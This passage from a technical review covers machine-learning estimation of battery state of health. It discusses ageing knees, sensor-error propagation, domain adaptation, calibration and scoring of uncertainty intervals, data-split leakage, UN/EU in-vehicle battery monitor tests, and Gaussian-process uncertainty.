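Two cells can have the same capacity and still be in different condition. In *The future of battery data and the state of health*, von Bülow, Heinrich and Paxton (2024) describe an experiment on two cells stored for 150 days, one at 100% SOC and 45 °C, the other at 80% SOC and 60 °C. Their capacities were similar afterwards, but one rapidly lost capacity when fast charging began. They conclude that a single SOH figure does not fully describe a battery's state, and propose using several quantities, including resistance and the total energy that has passed through the battery.

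This matters even for an estimator that only estimates present capacity. It relies on indirect signs such as resistance or the shape of the charging curve, and these depend on how the capacity was lost. If resistance rose whenever capacity fell in the training cells, the estimator may be using resistance as a proxy for capacity. It would then overestimate the SOH of a cell that lost capacity with little rise in resistance.

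The most damaging change in ageing is the knee, the point where capacity loss accelerates. *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories* (Attia, Bills and colleagues, 2022) defines it mathematically as the point where the capacity curve bends most sharply. Ageing often slows down at first, because a film of reaction products on the negative electrode partly protects the surface beneath it. A knee can follow when a process speeds itself up. For instance, when electrode particles crack and drop out of use, the rest carry more current and crack faster. In other cells, a fast process runs all along but causes a knee only when it overtakes the slower process that had been limiting capacity. A knee can also occur when a reserve runs out, such as an additive in the electrolyte, because its depletion doesn't affect capacity until the reserve is gone.

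Attia and colleagues use a simple formula to show how sensitive the knee is. It sets the remaining capacity after $n$ cycles, in percent, at

$$Q = 100 - e^{cn}, \qquad c = 1/150$$

The capacity is 98.1% after 100 cycles, 92.6% after 300 and 72.0% after 500. A straight line through the first two values gives 87.2% at cycle 500, an overestimate of 15 points. Two cells with $c$ 5% above and 5% below the formula's value differ in capacity by only 0.13 points at cycle 100, but by 9.4 points at cycle 500. A workshop capacity test could not reliably tell them apart at cycle 100.

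An SOH estimator trained only on early life has to extrapolate after a knee, even if it doesn't use the cycle count. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, can only return averages of its training values. If every training cell had an SOH above 92%, the forest will never return a value below 92%, whatever the readings. A neural network can return lower values, but it has no training examples in that range to determine how fast its estimate should fall.

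It is unclear whether the knee can be predicted early enough to be useful. Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026), in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries*, found correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 between the onset of the knee and the end of life in more than 250 laboratory cells. However, they located the knees from complete ageing records, which a battery in service doesn't have, and this limits the finding's practical use. Nominally identical cells also reach the knee at very different times. In two experiments that Attia and colleagues review, with 48 and 24 cells, initial capacity did not correlate with capacity at the end of life.

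### How a sensor error reaches the estimate

For small errors, the effect of a sensor fault on a learned estimate $\hat{y} = f(v, i, T)$ follows from the slope of the function:

$$\delta\hat{y} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\,\delta v + \frac{\partial f}{\partial i}\,\delta i + \frac{\partial f}{\partial T}\,\delta T$$

The SOC estimate of a network that has learned the NMC cell's voltage curve changes by about 0.1 points per millivolt, so a 20 mV offset shifts it by 2 points. Where the LFP curve is flattest, the estimate of a network that relied on voltage alone would change up to 200 times as much per millivolt. Trained LFP networks usually rely more on the history of the current, so an offset in the current sensor shifts their estimates instead.

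As in coulomb counting, random noise largely cancels over many readings, but an offset does not. Engineers who doubt a sensor can raise the voltage variance $r$ in a Kalman filter, but the slopes of a trained network are fixed. If the training data came from precise laboratory instruments, training did not penalise steep slopes.

Negri, Mingotti and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of AI-Based Battery SoC Estimation*, tested how sensor errors affect the estimates of a recurrent network trained on one discharge of one LFP cell. They created up to 1000 copies of the test data, added random errors of up to ±0.1% or ±1% to every voltage and current value, and took the range containing 95% of the resulting estimates. With errors of up to 1%, this range overlapped the interval around the reference SOC 99.7% of the time. With errors of up to 0.1%, it overlapped only 58% of the time,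 because the smaller sensor errors narrowed the range and it often no longer covered the network's own error. An uncertainty estimate that accounts only for sensor errors is therefore too small.

The network faced easier conditions in the experiment than it would in a car. Its inputs included the true SOC from earlier moments, which no BMS has, and the sensor errors were random, with no lasting offset. Zhao and colleagues attribute such offsets to ageing sensors and calibration errors.

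### How much accuracy do estimators lose?

The clearest measurements are of errors after a change in battery chemistry. In *Deep learning to estimate lithium-ion battery state of health*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used 65 cells from five manufacturers, in five groups that each had a different positive electrode material. They used four standard methods to estimate state of health (SOH) from part of the charging curve. The methods' average error was below 1% when the training data included SOH values from the group being tested. Without those values, the average error was above 5% and the largest was above 17.9%.

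Lu and colleagues also saw that the mix of states in the training data affected the errors. One of their groups contained mostly healthy cells, and networks trained on it did well on target cells that had aged little but worse on those that had aged to 85% or 80%. Discarding some training samples to balance the SOH values in each group reduced their own method's largest error from 10.1% to 8.9%.

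Su, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Data sufficiency for transferable lithium-ion battery periodical SOH estimation under resource constraints*, trained on cells cycled at 55 °C and tested on cells at lower temperatures, using features from nine stages of a fast charge. Features from the low-current stages were the best guide to capacity at a single temperature but transferred poorly to another, while those from the high-current stages transferred better but were less accurate at a single temperature. A developer who picks features by their accuracy at 25 °C may therefore pick the ones that lose accuracy first in winter. The features also transferred less well as the cells aged.

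A learned estimator can extrapolate beyond its training conditions when the relation it learned stays the same, but real cells don't guarantee that. *StateFormer* (Bai and Harris, 2026) trained a transformer on simulated cells at 25 °C to 35 °C and tested it at 40 °C and 45 °C, with noise in the current and voltage readings. The relative error stayed near 0.02%, and raising the noise from 1% to 10% only increased it to 0.028%. However, the noise averaged zero, and the simulation used the same ageing equations at every temperature. No new mechanism set in at 45 °C, so a network that learned those equations could extrapolate.

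Tests of new charging protocols can also be too easy if the training data include the same protocols. *Battery state of health estimation under fast charging via deep transfer learning* pooled data from cells charged under two families of protocols and split it into training and test sets. Both families appear in both sets, so the test contains no new protocol.

The transfer from laboratory to vehicle matters most and has the weakest evidence. Von Bülow and colleagues note that it involves two changes, from controlled cycling to real driving and from single cells to packs of hundreds. They mention a method of analysing the charging curve that gave usable SOH information for a cell but none for a whole battery system. Zhao and Træholt measured how far the patterns of use differ, but not how that difference affects an estimator. Bai and Harris's field test used five years of data from a home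 battery, but it covered voltage and temperature, which the system measures anyway, and not SOH. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From state estimation to active intelligence*, explain why evidence from vehicles is limited. Vehicle records usually contain no measured capacity, often cover only narrow ranges of SOC, and often come from sensors of uncertain calibration. The laboratory studies show real losses in accuracy, but nobody can convert them into an expected error for a given car.

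### Adapting the estimator to new batteries

Transfer learning reuses what an estimator learned on one set of batteries, the source, for another set, the target. In fine-tuning, the simplest form, an engineer trains a network on the source, keeps most of its layers fixed, and retrains the rest on a few target cells with measured SOH. Su and colleagues needed on average no more than 8% of the target cells' lifetime data to reach a median error of 1%. For a cell that lasts 2000 cycles, 8% is 160 cycles with a known capacity, which is easy to get in a laboratory but unrealistic in a car. Alternatively, an engineer can train the network on both sets together. In *Autonomous End-to-End SOH Prediction Services for Battery Systems via Temporal-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), adding one or two target batteries to the source data brought the root-mean-square error below 1.2 points in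 all six transfers tested.

Domain adaptation can do without SOH values from the target. It uses ordinary target readings to make the network's internal features look alike for both sets. Filgueira da Silva, Ozkan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Transfer Learning for Li-ion Battery State of Health Forecasting*, did this for forecasts of SOH one step ahead. An LSTM turns each input sequence into a feature vector $z$, and a further stage turns $z$ into SOH. Training then minimises

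$$\sum_{\text{source}} \left(SOH - \widehat{SOH}\right)^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(z^s, z^t)$$

The first term needs true SOH values, so only source cells contribute to it. The second term is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far the two sets of features differ:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(z^s, z^s)} + \overline{k(z^t, z^t)} - 2\,\overline{k(z^s, z^t)}, \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

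The bars denote averages over all pairs, and $k$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. If source and target features have the same distribution, vectors from different sets are on average as similar as vectors from the same set, and the expression is zero. With a single vector in each set, the expression is 0.79 when the two vectors are one $\sigma$ apart and 1.98 when they are three $\sigma$ apart. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much source accuracy to give up for a closer match. Filgueira da Silva and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by treating each batch of source cells in turn as if it were the target.

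Adversarial training has the same goal but uses a second network, which learns to tell from $z$ whether a sample came from the source or the target. The part of the estimator that produces $z$ learns to keep SOH estimates accurate while making the second network's guesses no better than chance. *Experimental Methods, Health Indicators, and Diagnostic Strategies for Retired Lithium-ion Batteries* (2025) reviews both techniques and reports clear gains in accuracy between different sets of batteries.

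Feature matching can greatly reduce the error. Filgueira da Silva and colleagues simulated NMC cells with small manufacturing differences and different charging and discharging currents. The root-mean-square error was 0.083% on source cells and 1.637% on target cells. Fine-tuning reduced the target error only slightly, to 1.591%, because SOH values were available only for the target cells' early life. Feature matching reduced it to 0.781%. Lu and colleagues combined feature matching with 300 separately trained networks, discarded those with outlying results and averaged the rest. Without any SOH values from aged target cells, their average error across chemistries was at most 1.43%. They needed both feature matching and the combined networks, since some individual networks had errors of up to 10%.

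Feature matching can bias the estimates when the source and target cells differ in their mix of states. If the source cells have an SOH between 90% and 100% and the target cells between 80% and 90%, a perfect match gives the older cells the features of newer ones, and their estimates come out about 10 points too high. Matching also cannot correct for a change in the relation between features and SOH. *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Mathematical Modelling for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation* notes that the target error depends on the source error, the distance between the two sets, and whether any single function could fit both well. Adaptation reduces only the distance. This may explain why the demonstrated gains are often confined to batteries of similar chemistry, format and cycling protocol, as *NOCE-Net* (2026) reports.

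Even where adaptation reduces the error, it does not make the stated uncertainty right. For the simulated cells, the source error after adaptation was 0.085%. If errors follow a bell curve, an engineer who relied on that figure would state 90% intervals of ±0.14 percentage points. On the target cells, these intervals would cover about 7% of the true values before adaptation and 14% after it. Adaptation halves the target error, but the intervals are still far too narrow because their width is based on the error on the source cells.

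Filgueira da Silva and colleagues used intervals of ±2.04 points, which they set from errors on held-out source cells. They present the 98.8% coverage on the three most unusual target cells as a success because it exceeds the intended 90%, but the intervals were too wide for a 90% claim. Their width is also hard to reconcile with the source error. If a tenth of the held-out errors reached 2.04 points, the root-mean-square error on those cells must have been at least 0.6 points, seven times that of the source test. The high coverage may be due more to this unexplained width than to adaptation.

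### Which changes can the BMS notice?

A BMS continuously records $x$ but rarely obtains $y$. It can therefore detect a change in its inputs, for instance by checking them against the training range, but the inputs alone don't show whether the same $x$ now corresponds to a different $y$. A cell model helps somewhat, because it predicts a voltage that the BMS can compare with the measured one.

| Change | Typical speed | What the BMS can notice | What stays hidden |
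|---|---|---|---|
| Cold weather | Hours | Temperature outside the training range | Size of the resulting error |
| New charging protocol | Abrupt | Unfamiliar current pattern | Size of the resulting error |
| Ageing fleet | Years | Slow movement of the features | Whether ageing or a sensor caused it |
| Sensor offset | Abrupt or gradual | Disagreement with a second sensor or a cell model | Small offsets that look like a change in SOC |
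| Cells of another chemistry | Abrupt | Voltages outside the training range | The error where the voltage ranges overlap |
| New ageing mechanism | Gradual, then fast | Sometimes resistance or curve shape | Processes with no electrical sign |

Abrupt changes are easier to catch than gradual ones because the BMS can compare readings from just before and just after. If a voltage sensor jumps by 30 mV while the car is parked, the cells appear to have gained or lost 3 percentage points of charge with no current flowing. If the same offset builds up by 1 mV a month, consecutive readings barely differ, yet after two and a half years the error is just as large. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline will absorb the drift. To catch it, the BMS needs a fixed baseline, such as the features recorded when the battery was new, but those features also change as the battery ages.

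Everything else has to wait for a reference value, which may take days or weeks for SOC and years for SOH. The knee makes this delay more harmful. In the formula of Attia and colleagues, an SOH value measured at cycle 100 is 0.8 points too high 50 cycles later, while one measured at cycle 450 is 7.9 points too high after the same interval. They add that some of the processes behind a knee have no detectable electrical signal, so the capacity loss itself can be the first sign.

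## How can one tell whether the stated uncertainty is right?

A single measurement cannot show whether a stated uncertainty was right. Suppose an estimator gives a 90% interval of 80% to 86% for SOH, and a capacity test then finds 79%. The stated uncertainty may still have been right, because one in ten such intervals should miss the true value. Engineers therefore have to check the stated probabilities against measured values from many cells.

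### Coverage and width

Let $y_i$ be the measured SOH of cell $i$, and let the estimator's interval for that cell run from $l_i$ to $u_i$. Over $n$ cells, the empirical coverage and the normalised mean width are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,], \qquad \text{width} = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - l_i)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the true value lies inside the interval and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest true values in the test.

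The table shows ten invented cells and two estimators. Both return the same point estimates with bell-shaped distributions, but the standard deviation is 3 points for the wide estimator and 1 point for the narrow one.

| True SOH | Point estimate | Wide 90% interval | Narrow 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 94.5 | 89.6–99.4 | 92.9–96.1 |
| 92 | 91.5 | 86.6–96.4 | 89.9–93.1 |
| 91 | 91.0 | 86.1–95.9 | 89.4–92.6 |
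| 89 | 90.0 | 85.1–94.9 | 88.4–91.6 |
| 88 | 87.5 | 82.6–92.4 | 85.9–89.1 |
| 86 | 86.5 | 81.6–91.4 | 84.9–88.1 |
| 85 | 84.0 | 79.1–88.9 | 82.4–85.6 |
| 81 | 83.0 | 78.1–87.9 | 81.4–84.6 (miss) |
| 78 | 81.0 | 76.1–85.9 | 79.4–82.6 (miss) |
| 74 | 78.0 | 73.1–82.9 | 76.4–79.6 (miss) |

The wide estimator's intervals are 9.9 points across and contain the true value for all ten cells, while the narrow estimator's are 3.3 points across and contain it for seven. Dividing these widths by the 20-point range of the true values gives normalised widths of 0.49 and 0.16.

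A developer could make the wide estimator look better by publishing only coverage, or the narrow one by publishing only width. Publishing both figures can still mislead. An estimator that outputs "0% to 100%" for nine cells and an interval of zero width for the tenth has 90% coverage but is useless for every cell. Normalised widths also depend on the choice of test cells. On cells between 84% and 94%, the same 3.3-point intervals from the narrow estimator would have a normalised width of 0.33, so widths in percentage points are easier to compare between studies.

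### The calibration curve

A 90% interval tests only one of the probabilities in a predictive distribution. The calibration curve repeats the test at every stated probability $p$:

$$\hat{c}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \in I_i(p)\,]$$

where $I_i(p)$ is the central interval that should contain the true value with probability $p$. For a well-calibrated estimator, $\hat{c}(p)$ is close to $p$ throughout. For the ten cells, four points on the two curves are:

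| Stated probability | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide estimator | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow estimator | 50% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The narrow estimator is exactly calibrated at the 50% level but badly miscalibrated at 99%. A controller that guards against rare, harmful errors depends on the high probability levels, so good calibration near the middle of the distribution helps it little.

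Some studies reduce the curve to one number. Madani, Hébert and colleagues (2025) compared SOH estimators across batteries in *Comparative Analysis of ML and DL Models* and included the expected and the maximum calibration error. In their usual form, these are the average and the largest gap between stated and observed probability. Over the four points above, the average gap is 12.8 percentage points for the wide estimator and 12.3 for the narrow one, which doesn't show that the wide estimator is too cautious and the narrow one overconfident.

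Central intervals also hide the direction of the misses. All three cells that the narrow estimator misses are in worse condition than its interval allows. Its 5% quantile, which a cautious controller might reasonably use, should be too high for one cell in twenty but is too high for three in ten. If misses in one direction are more dangerous, the engineer should test the quantile on that side separately.

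### Scores that combine coverage and width

A proper scoring rule gives each estimate a penalty, and the expected penalty is lowest when the estimator states the probabilities it actually has grounds for. This removes the incentive to widen or narrow intervals for show. The interval score for a $1-\alpha$ interval is

$$S_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\,0)$$

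The interval score penalizes the width of each interval and, if the true value falls outside it, the distance from the interval to that value, multiplied by $2/\alpha$. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each point of distance adds as much to the penalty as 20 points of width.

The negative log-likelihood uses the whole predictive distribution. It is $-\ln f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the probability density that the estimator gave to the value that turned out to be true. For a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

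$$-\ln f(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the cumulative distribution $F$ with a step that rises from 0 to 1 at the true value:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[t \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dt = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

The second form holds for a bell curve, where $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. The CRPS is in percentage points and equals the absolute error for a point estimate.

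| Average over the ten cells (lower is better) | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Interval score at 90% | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.20 | 2.52 |
| CRPS | 1.09 | 1.01 |

Negative log-likelihood favors the wide estimator, but the CRPS favors the narrow one. The cell at 74% SOH, which both estimators put at 78%, shows why. Its negative log-likelihood is 8.9 for the narrow estimator and 2.9 for the wide one, because this penalty grows with the square of the error in standard deviations. The CRPS grows only in proportion to the error, so the difference is smaller, with 3.4 for the narrow estimator and 2.6 for the wide one. The narrow estimator makes up that difference on the seven cells where it was accurate.

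The choice of score depends partly on how much harm a confident error would do. The log-likelihood suits applications where such an error would be very harmful, but a single faulty reference measurement can dominate it. The CRPS penalises confident errors less heavily and is less sensitive to faulty reference measurements. Neither score replaces the coverage and width figures, because an engineer can't tell from a score of 2.20 how often the interval will miss the true value.

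### What an average coverage hides

In the example, the narrow estimator covers all seven cells with an SOH of 85% or more and none of the three below that. A test set with many young cells would hide this. If 80% of the cells were young and had 100% coverage, and the other 20% were old and had 50%, the overall coverage would be 90%. An estimator with 90% intervals would then appear perfectly calibrated despite its poor coverage of old cells, whose condition matters most.

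An average coverage of 90% can also hide poor coverage at some temperatures. For example, coverage could be 97% in the 80% of tests run at 25 °C but only 62% in the 20% run at −10 °C. The same can happen with individual cells. If an estimator assesses 20 cells repeatedly and its intervals always contain the true value for 18 of them but never for the other two, one owner in ten always gets a wrong interval.

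Developers should report coverage and width separately for each temperature, age band and cell. This requires testing more cells, because each group needs enough of its own.

### How many cells does a 99% claim need?

A test on ten cells can hardly distinguish the two estimators above. If 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated and the cells are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten intervals contain the true value and a 7% chance that seven or fewer do.

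For a stronger claim, suppose an engineer tests $n$ independent cells and finds no misses. If the true coverage were only $c$, this would happen with probability $c^n$. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least $c$, the engineer needs

$$c^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln c}$$

A single miss raises the requirement by more than half:

| Claimed coverage | Cells needed with no miss | Cells needed with one miss |
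|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These are minimums. An estimator whose coverage is exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of having no misses in 299 cells. One with a true coverage of 99.9% has a 74% chance, so in practice the intervals need higher coverage than claimed to be likely to pass. Checking a 90% claim separately for each combination of four temperatures and three age bands takes 12 × 29 = 348 cells, even with no misses.

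Laboratory data sets usually contain far fewer cells than this, but thousands of cycles. The cycles do not make up for the shortage, because an estimator that is wrong about a cell today will probably be wrong about it tomorrow. If $k$ cells each contribute $m$ cycles, and $\rho$ is the correlation between misses on the same cell, the effective number of independent tests is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

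Ten cells with 1,000 cycles each provide 10,000 intervals, but with a correlation of 0.5 within each cell, these are equivalent to only about 20 independent tests. That is too few to check even a claim of 90% coverage. If the cells come from one production batch and were cycled in one laboratory with the same instruments, they may be equivalent to even fewer tests of how well the intervals would hold across a fleet.

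### How the data split changes the verdict

Before training, a developer divides the data into a training set and a test set. The usual quick method is to assign cycles at random, for instance 80% to training and 20% to testing. Almost every test cycle then has a nearly identical neighbour in the training set, since the chance that both of its neighbours are also in the test set is 4%.

A cell that falls from 100% to 80% SOH over 1,000 cycles loses an average of 0.02 points per cycle. A flexible network can learn to recognise this cell by a trait such as slightly high resistance, then return the SOH of a neighbouring cycle in the training set. Its test error would be about 0.02 points, but it would have learned nothing that applies to another cell. Engineers call this leakage because information about the test answers has leaked into training.

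Leakage distorts the uncertainty estimates as well as the accuracy. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 points on a random split and 1.5 points on new cells. Intervals of ±0.16 points, set from the smaller errors, will cover 90% of the random test set, because the same leak affects the test cycles, but only about 9% of the values on new cells. A calibration curve from the random split would not reveal the problem.

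Putting all cycles of a cell on the same side of the split prevents leakage between training and test data. Madani and colleagues consider validation designed to avoid leakage critical for SOH estimates that transfer to other batteries. A test on held-out cells still makes the estimator look better than it is if those cells share a chemistry, a temperature and a charging protocol with the training cells. To find out how the estimator performs in winter, the developer has to exclude every cold cell from training and test on those cells. The difference from a test under shared conditions can be large, as it was when Lu and colleagues withheld the SOH values of the chemistry under test. Splits by age matter too, because a test on the last third of each cell's life shows whether the intervals widen when the estimator has to extrapolate.

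Leaks can also occur before or after the split. If a developer smooths the readings across neighbouring cycles before the split, test readings enter the training data through the averages. Tuning the interval width on the test cells after the split has a similar effect. In the ten-cell example, a standard deviation of 1.8 points would improve the interval score to 8.1, better than either estimator's score, but an engineer would need ten different cells to check whether that width was right.

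### A study with two coverage figures

Readers should check a paper's coverage figures against each other, because those in the abstract and the results can differ. *A Unified Framework for Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Battery State of Health Estimation* (Lim and Wong, 2025) adds intervals to two existing kinds of neural network, one trained on fast-charging data from McMaster University and the other on ageing data from Oxford. The abstract gives a coverage of 62.88% and a mean width of 23.11% of the normalised SOH range. The results give the same width for the McMaster network but a coverage of 91.2%, and for the Oxford network a coverage of 89.8% and a width of 24.57%.

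The intervals had a nominal level of 95%, so they should miss the true value 5% of the time. At 62.9% coverage they miss about seven times as often as that, and at 91.2% not quite twice as often. Lim and Wong describe the higher figures as well calibrated but don't explain the lower one.

Their method makes both figures hard to interpret. To capture epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network 50 times with different random parts of it switched off, and they also tried several separately trained networks. To capture aleatoric uncertainty, they ran it on 50 copies of the data with added noise. With $\bar{x}$ and $s^2$ as the mean and variance of each set of outputs, the interval was

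$$\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{model}}+\bar{x}_{\text{data}}}{2} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{\text{model}}}{50}+\frac{s^2_{\text{data}}}{50}}$$

Dividing the variances by 50 gives the uncertainty of the average output, not of the battery's SOH. With 5,000 runs instead of 50, the intervals would be ten times narrower, with no new information about the battery. Without the division, the intervals would be about seven times wider, and the published width would grow to 163% of the whole SOH range. That is so implausible that the software may not have used the printed formula.

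The published root-mean-square error on the McMaster data, 0.01175, offers a rough check. If the error and the interval width are on the same scale, the average interval extends almost ten times this error on each side, and intervals of equal width could miss at most about 1% of the values. If the error is instead a fraction of full capacity and the width a fraction of a 20-point SOH range, the intervals are ±2.3 points against a typical error of 1.2 points. That would give about 95% coverage if the errors are normally distributed. The 91.2% figure therefore seems more likely than 62.9%, but this check does not resolve the inconsistency.

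Even the higher figure is weak evidence about new batteries. Lim and Wong split the data 80:20 "across cells and cycles", which appears to put cycles of the same cell in both sets. They used a different network for the Oxford data, so that result does not test transfer. SOC and voltage were the most influential inputs. A laboratory calculates SOC by dividing the counted charge by the cell's capacity, so if Lim and Wong's SOC values used the measured capacity, the network could work out the answer from its inputs. They acknowledge that coverage and width do not show whether the uncertainty rises with the error, and they plan to add the negative log-likelihood and tests on field data.

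### What the official tests check

Regulators have begun to test the health estimates in cars. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 22 requires every electric car and plug-in hybrid to have a monitor that estimates state of certified energy (SOCE), the energy a battery can now deliver as a percentage of the energy certified when the model was new. Part A of the in-use checks tests the monitor's accuracy. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's summary, *GTR 22*, gives the minimum SOCE for passenger cars as 80% for five years or 100,000 km and 70% for eight years or 160,000 km.

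UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 83 de las Naciones Unidas* (2026), the Spanish edition of UN Regulation No. 83, contains the procedure in its latest form. The manufacturer takes 3 to 16 used cars, reads each monitor, measures the true SOCE on a test drive and calculates the difference $x_i$, reading minus measurement. With $\bar{x}$ as the average difference and $s$ as its standard deviation, the rule is

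$$\text{pass if } \bar{x} \le 5 - (t_{P1}+t_{P2})\,s, \qquad \text{fail if } \bar{x} > 5 + (t_{F1}-t_{F2})\,s$$

If the average overstatement falls between the limits, the manufacturer tests another car. The $t$ values come from a table and shrink as the sample grows. With three cars and a standard deviation of 2 points, the monitor passes if the average is at most 0.8 points and fails if it is above 7.5. With 16 cars, both limits equal 5 points.

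This test checks only whether monitors overstate SOCE on average, so a monitor that understates it on average cannot fail, however large the error. Large individual errors can also cancel out. If half the cars overstated SOCE by 14 points, the other half understated it by 5, and the sample alternated between them, the average overstatement of 4.5 points would pass by the sixteenth car at the latest.

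In *Experimental Application of the Global Technical Regulation on In-Vehicle Battery Durability*, Patrone and Paffumi (2023) tried the check at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on a mid-size electric car almost seven years old. The car's battery software, written before the rule existed, showed 78%, while a full test drive gave 73.4%. Three cars with this 4.6-point difference would pass. However, a shortened version of the drive, which the test rules provide for long-range cars, gave 72.4%, and three cars with that 5.6-point difference would fail. The choice of test drive can therefore change the result for a monitor this close to the limit. When Patrone and Paffumi simulated cars whose readings and measurements each varied by about 1.6 points, 65% of the samples passed.

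Part B then judges the batteries by the monitor readings, which it treats as exact. A group of models passes if at least 90% of the readings, normally from 500 or more cars, exceed the minimum. If the true SOCE in a group were 66% and the monitors consistently showed 70.5%, the group could pass both parts at the eight-year minimum of 70%.

Neither part requires the monitor to supply an interval or a probability. A sample of 16 cars could not support a strong claim about intervals, because by the formula above, 16 cars without a miss show only that coverage is at least 83%. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026) makes these checks a condition of EU approval for new types of electric and plug-in hybrid cars and vans from 29 November 2026, and for all new ones a year later, with more time for small manufacturers.

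A planned amendment to the UN rule comes closer to a statement of confidence. UNECE's *GTR 22* (2026), a working draft from July, adds a "readiness status" and requires manufacturers to provide a procedure for getting a recent SOCE reading. UNECE describes the status as a way to determine whether conditions allow an accurate calculation. An owner could learn from it that a reading is unreliable, but not how large the error might be. The responsible working party scheduled a vote for November 2026.

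The EU Battery Regulation covers more kinds of battery but has no comparable accuracy test in its provisions on state of health. As adopted in 2023, its Article 14 requires the BMS of electric vehicles, light vehicles such as e-bikes, and stationary storage systems to hold up-to-date health data, which Annex VII lists. The list for electric vehicles contains only SOCE, while the list for the others includes remaining capacity and, where possible, remaining power and resistance. Neither list includes an uncertainty. Article 10 sets performance requirements for the batteries themselves. *Supporting the provisions in Art. 10 (5) of Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (Szczuka and Bruchhausen, 2026) proposes minimum values for efficiency, capacity fade and expected number of cycles, based on standard test procedures.

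## How do Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks and ensembles produce uncertainty?

Many functions from sensor readings to battery state fit the same training data almost equally well. Ordinary training keeps only one of them, while Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks and ensembles keep many and use the spread of their outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Where training examples are plentiful, the functions must give similar outputs, so the spread is small. Elsewhere the outputs can differ by an amount that depends on the method and its settings, so the width of the interval for an unfamiliar battery is partly the engineer's choice.

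### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process estimates the state of a cell by comparing its readings with those of every training example. The comparison uses a *kernel*, a function that sets how strongly the outputs for two inputs should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \theta^2 \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\sum_d \left(\frac{x_d - x'_d}{\ell_d}\right)^2\right]$$

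Here $\theta$ is the typical distance of the state from its average, and the length scale $\ell_d$ is the distance along input $d$ over which the state stays similar. Let $K$ hold the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ those between each training input and the new input. If $y$ holds the training outputs with their average subtracted, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance, the predictive distribution is a bell curve with mean and variance

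$$\mu_* = k_*^T (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \Sigma_* = \sigma_n^2 + \theta^2 - k_*^T (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The average is added back to $\mu_*$ at the end. The first two terms of the variance give the uncertainty for a cell unlike any in the training data. The last term is how much the training examples reduce this uncertainty, and it shrinks towards zero as the new input moves away from them.

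With one training cell, each matrix becomes a single number. Suppose the process estimates SOH from internal resistance, with an average SOH of 90%, $\theta$ = 5 points, $\sigma_n$ = 1 point and a length scale of 0.5 milliohms. The training cell has a resistance of 2.0 milliohms and an SOH of 96%.

| Resistance of the new cell | Estimated SOH | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
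| 2.0 milliohms | 95.8% | 1.4 points | 93.5–98.1% |
| 2.5 milliohms | 93.5% | 4.1 points | 86.7–100.3% |
| 3.5 milliohms | 90.1% | 5.1 points | 81.7–98.5% |

The interval widens with distance from the training data, as it should, but the standard deviation can never exceed $\sqrt{\theta^2+\sigma_n^2}$, which is 5.1 points here, and the estimate returns to the average of the training data. A cell whose resistance has risen by 75% is probably badly aged. If its true SOH is 70%, that value is almost four standard deviations below the estimate. The fit sets $\theta$ from the training cells, so a process trained on a young fleet with little variation in SOH would give an even narrower interval.

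The variance formula does not contain $y$. As with the Kalman filter, surprising data affect the stated uncertainty only through the settings, which engineers usually choose by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training outputs under the model:

$$\log p(y) = -\frac{1}{2}y^T(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y - \frac{1}{2}\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I| - \frac{N}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the $N$ examples and the second penalises flexibility. The function can have several local maxima. For example, a rapidly varying function with little noise and a smooth function with a lot of noise may both explain the same scattered points. An optimiser can settle on the worse explanation if it starts in the wrong place, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points. If it returned a length scale of 5 milliohms instead of 0.5, the estimate for the cell at 3.5 milliohms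 would be 95.5%, with a 90% interval of only 92.2% to 98.8%. The algebra would still be correct, but the process would treat one distant cell as strong evidence.

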